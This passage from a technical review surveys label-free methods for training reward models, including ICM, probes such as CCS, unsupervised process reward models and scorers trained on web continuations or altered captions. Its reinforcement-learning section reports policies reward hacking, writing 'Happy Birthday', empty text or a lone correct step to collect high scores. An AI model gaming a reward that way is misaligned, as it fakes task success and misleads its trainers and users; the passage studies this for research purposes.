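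In Wen and colleagues' first experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reward model trained on nearly 400,000 pseudo-labels beat one trained on human labels, which seems to conflict with the previous result. But those human labels contained errors and disagreements, whereas the benchmarks measure accuracy against golden labels. The two results are compatible if a large set of noisy human labels is less useful for training than a large set of accurate ones. Nobody has run ICM itself on the 30,000-example sets.

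Its cost is one reason. Checking a proposed label means predicting every label found so far, so a search that ends with n labels needs at least about n²/2 predictions:

| Examples | Minimum number of predictions |
|---|---|
| 256 | about 33,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 million |
| 30,000 | 450 million |

Labelling 256 examples with Llama-3.1-70B took hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs. The compute required grows with the square of the number of examples, so 15 times as much data needs 225 times as much compute. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, and its compute grows only in proportion to the data.

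### An attempt to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM's published code on two of the datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. With so few examples, 46% is indistinguishable from chance. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65%, then declined to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that these were the settings they had used, and other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar problems.

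The cause is unknown, but one possible cause is the high weight on predictability. In the previous section's invented example, identical labels scored much better than correct ones at α = 50, so a search could improve its score while making its labels worse.

Mahbub and colleagues had more success with ICM on preference pairs in June 2026, again at α = 50. They repeated each search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score. This safeguard needs no labelled data, but it works only if failed searches score lower. Their task was also easier, because they named the type of user in the prompt and defined the types by keywords such as "concise" or "step by step", which correspond to features that are easy to see in an answer. Each search took four to six hours. They used one configuration throughout, but warn that the temperatures, number of initial labels and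 decay rate may need tuning for other kinds of data.

### Why early stopping needs labels

If accuracy reaches 75% before it falls, researchers need labelled examples to find the peak and stop training there. Without labels, they can observe only the method's score, its confidence and the number of contradictions, all of which can improve during a collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to report a method's peak accuracy, especially when the peak is brief.

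Stopping after a fixed number of steps, learned from another task that has labels, would avoid the problem only if accuracy peaked at a predictable time, and it may not. When Qiu and colleagues ran a small Llama model for 40 rounds, its accuracy peaked at round 19.6 on average, with a standard error of 1.6 rounds over 100 runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 16 rounds, so many runs must have peaked near the beginning and many near the end. Stopping at round 20 would have missed the best answers in most of them.

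Forty labelled pairs would usually be enough to catch a failure as large as the one on Alpaca. A check that rejects any set of pseudo-labels that is right on 24 or fewer of the 40 would accept pseudo-labels that are 75% accurate about 97% of the time, and would reject ones that are 46% accurate about as often. Finding the exact peak, or noticing the blog task's drift from 65% to 60%, would take hundreds of labels. The check also requires people who can judge the task reliably, and the method is most needed for tasks where they can't.

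### Tests under less favourable conditions

All the results so far come from datasets that suit label-free methods. They contain about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that break each condition in turn.

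Instead of running ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in the January study. They compared it with prompting without examples, prompting with random labels, and several linear probes. The label-free probes included CCS and the simpler principal component analysis (PCA) method, which uses the direction in which paired activations differ most. Another probe was trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would transfer to harder tasks. They used prompts and probes with golden labels to estimate the best achievable performance.

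The comparison gives the label-free probes two advantages. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose which direction of each probe means "true", so no probe could be reversed. They also read the activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K. A developer without labels could do neither, and so could also get the sign or layer wrong, in addition to the failures below.

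### When another feature stands out more

Canavan and colleagues extended the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues with distracting features to more methods, using pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each. The model had to judge the claim that one response was more correct than the other, which has the same form as a preference comparison. In each experiment, they gave one randomly chosen solution an irrelevant advantage:

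- *Sycophancy*: the user mentions that a professor gave the same answer as this solution.
- *Punctuation*: the solution contains extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- *Tense*: the solution is in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. The altered punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and the altered tense by at most 2. Cluster-Norm, the normalisation method designed to remove such distractions, did not appreciably help CCS or PCA when the professor's opinion was present.

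Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient than punctuation or tense, but they do not measure salience separately. Unlike the other cues, a professor's answer would normally be good evidence, and nothing in a single prompt shows that this one was chosen at random. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a sensible inference from misleading information. Labelled training data would correct that inference by showing that the professor is wrong half the time, but a label-free method has no such correction.

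The LIAR dataset gives a cleaner example of a wrong-feature solution. It consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning more closely than correctness. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every label-free or easy-task method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning more closely.

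The same thing happened with Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave labels that followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Naming the right feature in the instruction therefore does not reliably make a method use it. The instruction to choose the more helpful answer is vaguer than the instruction in either of these tests.

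Another worry is that a search for coherent labels could settle on a false set, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such sets will conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, although they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Knowledge of the facts does not rule out the LIAR labels in these experiments, because they are coherent answers to a different question from the one in the prompt and involve no false belief about the world.

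### Unbalanced training sets

Canavan and colleagues next varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%, and tested how well every method scored correct solutions above incorrect ones. In principle, an extreme imbalance should ruin CCS. If every solution is wrong, then every text that ends in "True" makes a false statement and every text that ends in "False" makes a true one. The last word then fully determines whether a text is true, so normalisation, which removes the average difference between the two groups, should also remove the difference in truth.

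CCS and PCA did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set. Both did significantly worse with only correct solutions. The paper does not explain this difference. Incorrect solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation related to truth after normalisation.

Most preference data avoid this problem. If each pair appears in both orders, exactly half of the claims "the first answer is better" are true. The problem arises again when a model has to judge single answers or steps, because nobody knows in advance how many are correct. It also affects bootstrapping, which fills its prompts with equal numbers of True and False labels.

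### Questions without a definite answer

The last condition is the most relevant to preferences because people often disagree about them. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims.

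To measure this, they calculated how much of the spread in all the scores comes from differences among the mathematics solutions. With G for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on politics, equally weighted,

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²)

The result is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every label-free and easy-task method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked mathematics solutions well. If the mean scores on political claims and mathematics are equal, a result below 60% implies that the political scores vary at least 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

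A low value can also arise when mathematics and political scores have different means. Suppose their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5 respectively. The relative confidence is 94% if the means are equal, but falls to 33% if they differ by 4. CCS failed in roughly this way, separating mathematics from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This failure is more worrying for a reward model because the method gave confident labels on a question of values, and checking only its accuracy on mathematics would not have revealed the problem.

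### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines up to 256 random or PCA probes, in the hope that one of them will have found the right feature even if the most salient feature is the wrong one. It weights the probes by consensus, keeping each new probe's direction if it agrees with the ensemble on more than half of the training examples and reversing it otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but the ensemble then favours whatever most of them respond to, even if that is political leaning.

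The other remedy adds labels from the easy number-comparison task. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard data plus an ordinary labelled loss for the easy data. Another weights each probe in an ensemble according to how often it scores a true claim above a false one on the easy task. A probe that does so 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, and about 3,000 times the weight of a reversed probe that does so 10% of the time. A few easy labels can therefore determine the sign and reduce the influence of irrelevant probes, provided that "true" has the same direction in both tasks.

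Neither remedy worked reliably. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, and one of them ranked mathematics solutions poorly in the test with political claims. For preferences, it is also hard to find a suitable easy task. Comparing numbers partly resembles judging factual claims, but it is less clear which easy comparisons would teach a probe to recognise helpful answers without also teaching it to prefer, say, longer ones.

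### Failures that stay unnoticed

It is uncertain how far these results apply to ICM. ICM scores a whole set of labels at once, which might make it more resistant than bootstrapping to a distracting feature, or might lead it to favour that feature because it is so easy to predict. Canavan and colleagues also did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, and they acknowledge that the mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial. Wen and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to either study. In a separate online discussion, Wen maintains that unsupervised elicitation has the potential to work for superhuman abilities. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple techniques they tested to do so, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

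Researchers can identify all these failures in experiments because they keep the correct labels for testing. A developer who needs a label-free method usually has no such labels, so a reward model that has learned the wrong feature can look like a success. Its predictions are confident and rarely contradict one another, and it may score well on GSM8K or a standard preference dataset. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could measure its accuracy on real cases, and its flaws might remain hidden until it failed catastrophically. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but warn that real tasks may contain difficulties that no benchmark includes.

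## Unsupervised process reward models: joint scoring with an entropy bonus

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, so it can show where the reasoning first goes wrong. It can also catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found errors in 3.5% of solutions to school problems and 51.8% of solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

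Step labels are expensive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, a widely used human-labelled dataset with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the cases, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Cheaper methods judge a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, so they require a known answer.

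*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, published in May 2026 by Artyom Gadetsky, Maxim Kodryan and three colleagues at EPFL, uses neither step labels nor final answers. Its unlabelled data are single worked solutions, not preference pairs. The method is still relevant to preference data because it produces a reward model that ranks answers and trains policies, and because its objective runs into same-label collapse. The objective also rewards uncertainty, which entropy minimisation penalises.

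### Scoring the position of the first error

The method looks only for the first error, since it is often unclear whether later steps that build on a mistake count as right. In a solution with T steps, the position j of the first error runs from 1 to T, and j = T + 1 means that there is no error. The score for a candidate position takes four steps to compute:

1. Put "+" after every step before j and "−" after step j, and end the text there. If j = T + 1, put "+" after every step.
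2. Give this text to a language model, with instructions to judge each step by one of the two marks.
3. Read the probability that the model assigns to each mark, rescaled so that "+" and "−" add up to one.
4. Add the logarithms of these probabilities:

S(j) = log p₁(+) + … + log pⱼ₋₁(+) + log pⱼ(−)

For j = T + 1, the sum contains only "+" terms.

Suppose a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% tax. A three-step solution says that 25% of 40 is 10, that 40 − 10 = 35, and that 35 plus 10% is 38.50. The model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after step 1, 0.30 after step 2 and 0.60 after step 3, in each case with "+" after the earlier steps. (These probabilities are invented.)

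| First error | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | log 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.050 |
| Step 2 | log 0.95 + log 0.70 | −0.41 | 0.665 |
| Step 3 | log 0.95 + log 0.30 + log 0.40 | −2.17 | 0.114 |
| None | log 0.95 + log 0.30 + log 0.60 | −1.77 | 0.171 |

Step 2, which contains the slip, has the highest score. The four probabilities add up to one, so the score is the log-probability of a position. Each solution has exactly one first-error position, so its labels cannot contradict one another and the method needs no consistency rule. Reversal is also less of a risk than under entropy minimisation, because the instructions define "+" and "−".

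### Scoring many solutions together

A language model's judgement of a single solution can be poor. The EPFL team therefore puts a batch of solutions into one text, each with its candidate marks, so that the earlier ones serve as worked examples for the later ones. The joint score is the average over the batch:

S(j₁, …, j_N) = (1/N) Σₙ log p(jₙ | solution n, earlier solutions and their marks)

This resembles ICM's mutual predictability, but each label depends only on the labels before it, as in Qiu and colleagues' definition of coherence.

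Members of the same group had already tried such a score on ordinary classification and question answering. In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B without labels. This raised average accuracy on 13 language tasks by 23 points and matched fine-tuning with labels on six of them.

On worked solutions, the EPFL team found that the joint score was usually higher for error positions close to the true ones. The exceptions were the two forms of same-label collapse, in which every solution is marked wrong at step one or every solution is marked free of errors. Suppose the model gives each true position a probability of 0.5, so the correct labelling scores −0.69. If a run of solutions marked wrong at step one raises the probability of another such label to 0.95, the collapsed labelling scores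 about −0.05, well above the correct one.

### The correction for identical labels

The team added a penalty for batches dominated by these two labels. Each solution has a weight W = 1 + log √(T + 1), which grows slowly with its length. Let M be the total weight of the batch, and C the weight of the solutions labelled either wrong at step one or free of errors. The penalty is

(1/N) × max(0, C − 0.75M)

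A typical training batch has about 13 solutions of six steps each, which gives each solution a weight of 1.97. Complete collapse then lowers the joint score by 0.49. The penalty is 0.04 if ten of the 13 solutions have the same label, and zero if nine do.

The EPFL team describes this as a weak safeguard against severe collapse, which seems right. In the example above, the collapsed labelling would still score higher after the penalty (−0.54 against −0.69). The penalty also does not apply to a batch in which every solution goes wrong at step two, although a language model could learn to predict that label too. It also relies on an assumption about the data, since the true labels would themselves incur a penalty of about 0.3 if 90% of the solutions were free of errors. Changing the 75% threshold made no significant difference to the results on this dataset.

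Gadetsky and colleagues had addressed the same problem differently in 2025, by rewarding the entropy of the average prediction. This balance term from information maximisation favours an even spread of labels. It suits error positions less well, because solutions differ in length and there is no reason to expect first errors to be spread evenly across positions.

### The entropy bonus

The joint score is the training signal for a separate process reward model, uPRM. This model is the same language model with a small set of trainable weights and a new output layer that gives the probability that each step is correct. Those probabilities determine the probability of each possible first-error position, as in the table above.

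During training, uPRM draws a position for each solution in the batch, and the language model computes a joint score for these draws. Each update then makes higher-scoring draws more likely. To reduce noise, the update compares each draw's score with the average score over all positions in that solution. A small additional network estimates how the draws affect the scores of later solutions. After training, uPRM reads one solution at a time, so it does not need to process the long joint texts.

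The full objective is to maximise

average joint score + (γ/N) Σₙ H(pₙ)

where pₙ is uPRM's distribution over positions in solution n, H is its entropy and γ is a positive weight. The second term is the entropy bonus, which rewards uPRM for staying uncertain.

For a solution scored on its own, the best distribution under this objective is proportional to exp(S(j)/γ). In the shirt example, it gives these probabilities:

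| γ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

At γ = 1, uPRM would reproduce the language model's own probabilities, and higher values of γ flatten them. The positions keep the same ranking by probability, so the entropy bonus limits confidence without correcting mistakes.

The same calculation applies to a preference pair. If the language model prefers A with probability 0.8, the best margin for a scalar scorer is log(0.8/0.2)/γ, which is 1.39 at γ = 1, 0.46 at γ = 3 and 0.15 at γ = 9. Entropy minimisation has no finite optimum, so its margins keep growing. The bonus therefore stops the margins from growing without limit, but a wrong feature that the language model favours would still determine the ranking.

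Joint scoring changes the picture, because the label of one solution affects how predictable the others are. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares three values of γ:

- At γ = 1, the entropy fell to near zero by step 400 of training, and the joint score was the highest of the three.
- At γ = 3, the entropy declined gradually.
- At γ = 9, the predictions stayed nearly uniform, which is close to indifference.

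The collapse at γ = 1 probably comes from joint scoring, since separate scoring would have left uPRM as uncertain as the language model. Confident labels that fit a common pattern can make one another more predictable, whether or not the pattern is true. Choosing γ by the joint score would therefore have selected the collapsed model.

Instead, the team watched the training curves and chose γ = 3 because it avoided both extremes. This method needs no labels, but it detects only a loss of uncertainty. A model that slowly settled on a wrong feature could produce a curve that looks just as good. The comparison also plots only entropy and joint score, so it does not show how much the collapse at γ = 1 would have reduced accuracy.

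### The supervision already in the scoring model

The team computed the joint score with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and also built uPRM on it. Unlike the base models in most ICM experiments, this model was already instruction-tuned. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), that tuning used millions of examples, including mathematics problems, and two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage used a reward model to assess qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

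The EPFL team states that none of this training used step-correctness labels. The method is unsupervised in that sense, but the scoring model got some of its ability to judge mathematics from earlier supervision. The experiments do not show whether a base model would do as well.

Training used the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. It took about 5.5 hours on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version trained on the same solutions with labels.

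### Finding errors

The most direct test is ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 3,400 solutions with expert labels. A model must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. A model that labels every solution correct gets zero, as does one that always picks step one as the error, so the score detects same-label collapse.

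The table gives F1 scores as percentages. In the first row, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judges each solution separately, using only the probabilities of the marks. In the third row, the same model writes a critique before answering. The supervised model in the last row is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's labels.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
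|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, marks only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Judge, written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| Supervised model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

uPRM beat the marks-only judge by 8 to 13 points. The gain of up to 15 points that the EPFL team highlights is in accuracy on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, which rose from 19% to 34%. uPRM therefore still missed the first error in about two thirds of them, and it also found fault with 52% of the correct solutions in that set.

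The team attributes the gain to joint scoring, which is plausible. Unlike the judge, uPRM was also trained, but training on separate scores would only have taught it to imitate the judge. The result is less impressive against a stronger baseline. When Zheng and colleagues let the same language model write a critique, it did slightly better than uPRM on average, and a majority vote over eight critiques reached 52.2. uPRM's advantage over both methods is speed, because it doesn't have to write anything.

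Supervised models have since scored much higher. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model that writes an analysis of each step and has access to the steps that follow.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

A process reward model can also select the best of several solutions. The EPFL team tested uPRM in best-of-N selection and in a tree search that uses uPRM to choose which partial solutions to continue. They scored each solution by uPRM's score for its last step, and compared the results with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer.

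The tree search helped small policies most. With 256 samples, it raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 14.6% for a single sample to 31.7%, which was 6.9 points above majority voting and 2.8 points above best-of-N. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 4.4 points over majority voting. With larger policies, majority voting was hard to beat and the tree search made results worse.

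In another test, uPRM and nine supervised reward models each chose among eight solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. uPRM chose a correct solution 60.1% of the time, and the supervised models did so 60.0% to 60.8% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%.

The test hardly separates good reward models from bad ones, so this result is weak evidence of parity with supervision. Math-Shepherd, an older model that averages only 31.5 on ProcessBench, scored 60.4% here, the same as the supervised model in the table above. When a strong policy writes all the candidates, the remaining mistakes may be ones that none of these reward models can detect.

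### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A policy trained on a reward model's scores may learn to raise the score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Process rewards are especially prone to this if training adds up the scores of all the steps, because the policy can then collect reward from steps that are easy to get right. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that such a policy learned to write about its approach without ever solving the problem, and that training collapsed within 25 training steps.

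Their alternative, PURE, rewards a solution according to its worst step. This delayed the hacking, but the policy began to exploit the reward model at training step 270. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and received high scores because the reward model could not detect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues concluded that hacking is inevitable when a process reward model is the only source of reward.

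*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tests this claim using PURE with three Qwen2.5 policies. The supervised reward model in these runs has the same architecture as uPRM and was trained on the same solutions, but with PRM800K's labels. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, over three runs where available. An asterisk marks results from the last saved checkpoint before reward hacking began.

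| Policy | Reward for correct answers | Supervised model | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6* |

Both mathematics policies trained on uPRM's rewards for all 532 steps with no sign of hacking. With the supervised model's rewards, the larger policy collapsed within 50 steps and the smaller after several hundred. Cheng and colleagues had recommended rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems as a safeguard, but this did not reliably help the EPFL team. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the supervised run collapsed earlier with this addition than without it.

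Hacking did occur with uPRM on the general model, Qwen2.5-7B. It began around step 100, compared with step 30 for the supervised reward model. The policy produced empty or meaningless text under the supervised reward model, while under uPRM it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, the policy wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3, and uPRM scored this response 0.99.

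The EPFL team calls this milder, and the text is more sensible, but a user would get no answer in either case. uPRM also judged the step correctly. The problem comes from rewarding a solution by its worst step, which lets a single safe step beat a complete solution that contains one doubtful step. A more accurate process reward model would not remove that incentive. This failure is easy to notice without labels, because answer length drops sharply.

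To find out why uPRM held up better, the team trained another reward model with ordinary supervision on labels that uPRM had produced. The empty answers did not return, but Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the reward, this time by writing its whole solution as one long step. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the labels, not the training method. It is still unknown why uPRM's labels would make a reward model harder to exploit than human labels do.

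Other process reward models have not shown the same robustness. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of three such models as the only reward. Each time, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 steps. uPRM was not among the three, and the EPFL team used it to train only Qwen2.5 policies, which belong to the same model family as uPRM.

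## Pairs whose better answer is known from how they were made

The objectives described so far use a model's existing predictions to decide which answer in a pair is better. If researchers already know this from how they made the pair, they can instead train a reward model with the ordinary labelled loss.

Because the better answer in each pair is known, the loss penalises reversal and indifference. Wrong-feature solutions become the main danger, since any feature that separates originals from damaged copies lowers the loss just as well as quality does.

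### Continuations of web text

Fan and colleagues make their pairs from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They join the pages into one stream of text and cut it into pieces of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each piece are the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 are the preferred answer. The rejected answers are the last 1,024 tokens of the other pieces in the same training batch.

For a batch of B pieces, let s(pᵢ, rⱼ) be the score of continuation j after prompt i. The main loss compares each true continuation with all the others:

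L_BT = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/(B − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ −log σ(s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ))

A second term, the score-centring penalty, grows with the square of the scores:

L_centre = (1/B) Σᵢ [s(pᵢ, rᵢ)² + (1/(B − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(pᵢ, rⱼ)²]

Training minimises L_BT + c × L_centre, with c = 0.01.

One page in the data asks for the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a 56-foot diagonal, and another discusses Fermat's principle in optics. Suppose a batch contains these two pages and one on compound interest, with the invented scores below. The scores for the true continuations are on the diagonal.

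| Prompt | Room continuation | Optics continuation | Interest continuation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | **2** | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Optics | −1 | **1** | 0 | 0.22 |
| Interest | 1 | −1 | **0** | 0.81 |

In the first row, the true continuation scores higher by 2 and by 1, which gives losses of 0.13 and 0.31. In the last row, the scorer wrongly gives the room continuation a higher score than the true one, and that comparison has a loss of 1.31. L_BT is the average of the three rows, 0.42. L_centre is 2.33, which adds only 0.02 to the total.

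A batch of B pieces supplies B(B − 1) comparisons, so 3 pieces give 6 and 32 give 992. Fan and colleagues argue that the rejected continuations are useful because they come from similar pages. Topic, style and format often aren't enough to identify the true continuation, so the scorer has to consider whether the text follows from the prompt.

### What the penalty on large scores does

Adding 10 to every score in the first row of the example would leave L_BT unchanged but raise the weighted penalty from 0.02 to 0.86. The penalty therefore keeps the scores for each prompt close to zero.

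It also stops the scale of the scores from growing. If the true continuation wins every comparison and the rejected ones all have the same score, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4.

The effect was clearest in best-of-N selection on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers. Fan and colleagues measured the gain at whichever N gave the highest accuracy. The gain was 2.8 points without the penalty and either 5.2 (in the paper's text) or 5.4 (in a table) with it. Their project page repeats both figures, so it is unclear which is right, but either is nearly twice the gain without the penalty.

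The peak gain understates the difference the penalty made. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small N and then declined, eventually falling below chance. With the penalty, accuracy rose with N and then levelled off.

Shifting or rescaling all the scores for a prompt would not change which answer scores highest, so the benefit must come from changes in the ranking. The paper's hypothesis is that the penalty leaves fewer bad answers with extremely high scores, which do more harm as N grows.

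### What the web text taught

Training used 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 pieces. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on mathematics. The table shows how the gains, in points, changed with the recipe.

| Recipe | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch of 32) | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
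| Batch of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Cuts only between sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Lower-quality web text | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| No score penalty | 16.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

Larger batches give more comparisons from the same text. Across the training set, a batch size of 8 gives about 50,000 comparisons and a batch size of 32 gives about 220,000.

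Cutting only between sentences removed almost all of the overall gain. Fan and colleagues suggest that mid-sentence cuts make rejected continuations harder to tell from the true one, so the scorer has to learn finer distinctions of meaning. Mid-sentence cuts also let the scorer check whether the words on either side fit together grammatically, which has little to do with answer quality. However, the large gain on mathematics suggests that the scorer learned more than grammatical fit.

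In the last row of the table, every category gained more without the penalty than with it, yet the overall gain was smaller. This could not happen if each row described a single checkpoint, so the figures are probably peaks from different points in training, and finding those peaks requires a labelled benchmark.

The gains also start from a low level. Before training, when their output layers had random weights, five scorers averaged 26% on RewardBench 2, close to chance. The trained Llama scorer reached 36.2%. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%. The strongest scorer trained on web text reached 57.0%, but it was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had extensive instruction training.

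Fan and colleagues also used this Qwen scorer to train policies. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on the MATH benchmark, close to the 41.9% and 43.9% it reached with two Skywork reward models. It reached 39.9% with the same Qwen scorer before that scorer was trained on web text, so training the scorer on web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points. The larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 42.3% to 43.7% with the trained scorer and to 42.8% with the untrained one. These figures are the best of five passes through the data.

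The method may be more useful as preparation for labelled training. Training on a set of curated preference pairs raised the Llama base model's RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points. The gain was 10.4 points if the model had first trained on web continuations, and 13.1 points for the instruction-tuned version.

Saving money is a weak reason to use it in place of an AI judge, and avoiding the judge's biases is a better one. By the paper's own estimate, GPT-4o could label ten public preference datasets, about 849,000 pairs in total, for less than $2,000.

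### Captions with one fact changed

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to images, but most of their rejected answers are edited copies of the preferred one. Their reward model is a linear scorer on top of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text. The scorer averages the activations of one intermediate layer over the tokens of a caption and takes a weighted sum of the averages. With the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, only the 2,048 weights in this sum are trainable.

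In the set of 15,000 pairs used in most of the tests, 65% of the rejected captions differ from the original only in words for colour, number, size or position. Another 17% end with part of a different caption, 10% have some sentences removed and the rest reordered, and 8% are captions of other images. A simple program makes all these changes, and it produced a larger set of 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

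The loss compares each original caption in a batch of eight with all eight rejected captions. Only eight of these 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own altered copy.

The largest scorer, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. But on another benchmark, MMRB2, the scorer averaged 59.9%, while the Qwen model it was built on averaged 64.6% when asked to judge answers in words. The scorer is faster, because it processes each answer once and generates no text.

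### The ideal score is a density ratio

What such a scorer learns depends on how its originals differ from its negatives, as the rejected answers are also known. Li and colleagues prove that, if the scorer could assign any score to any caption, the best score for caption y of image x would be

s*(x, y) = (1/β) log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) + C

Here p(y | x) is the probability of y among the originals for that image, and q(y | x) is its probability among the negatives. C is a constant, and β is a fixed number that multiplies the margins in the loss (0.1 in their experiments).

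The proof considers two captions, a and b. In a random comparison, a is the original and b the negative with probability p(a)q(b), and their roles are reversed with probability p(b)q(a). The loss is lowest when the predicted preference for a equals the share of these comparisons in which a is the original:

σ(β(s(a) − s(b))) = p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a))

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

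β(s(a) − s(b)) = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))

The density ratio satisfies this equation for every pair of captions at once.

The formula has no term for quality, so the ideal score can favour long captions simply because they are more common among the originals. Suppose 60% of originals are long but only 20% of negatives are, the two groups don't differ in any other way, and β = 1. The ideal score of a long caption is then higher than that of a short one by log(0.6/0.2) − log(0.4/0.8), or 1.79. The scorer therefore assigns a probability of 0.86 to the long caption being the better one, even if both are equally accurate.

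Making half the captions long in both groups would not necessarily solve this. Suppose 80% of originals are long when the scene is busy and short when it is simple, while 80% of negatives follow the opposite pattern. A scorer that can see the image can then still use length to help identify the original.

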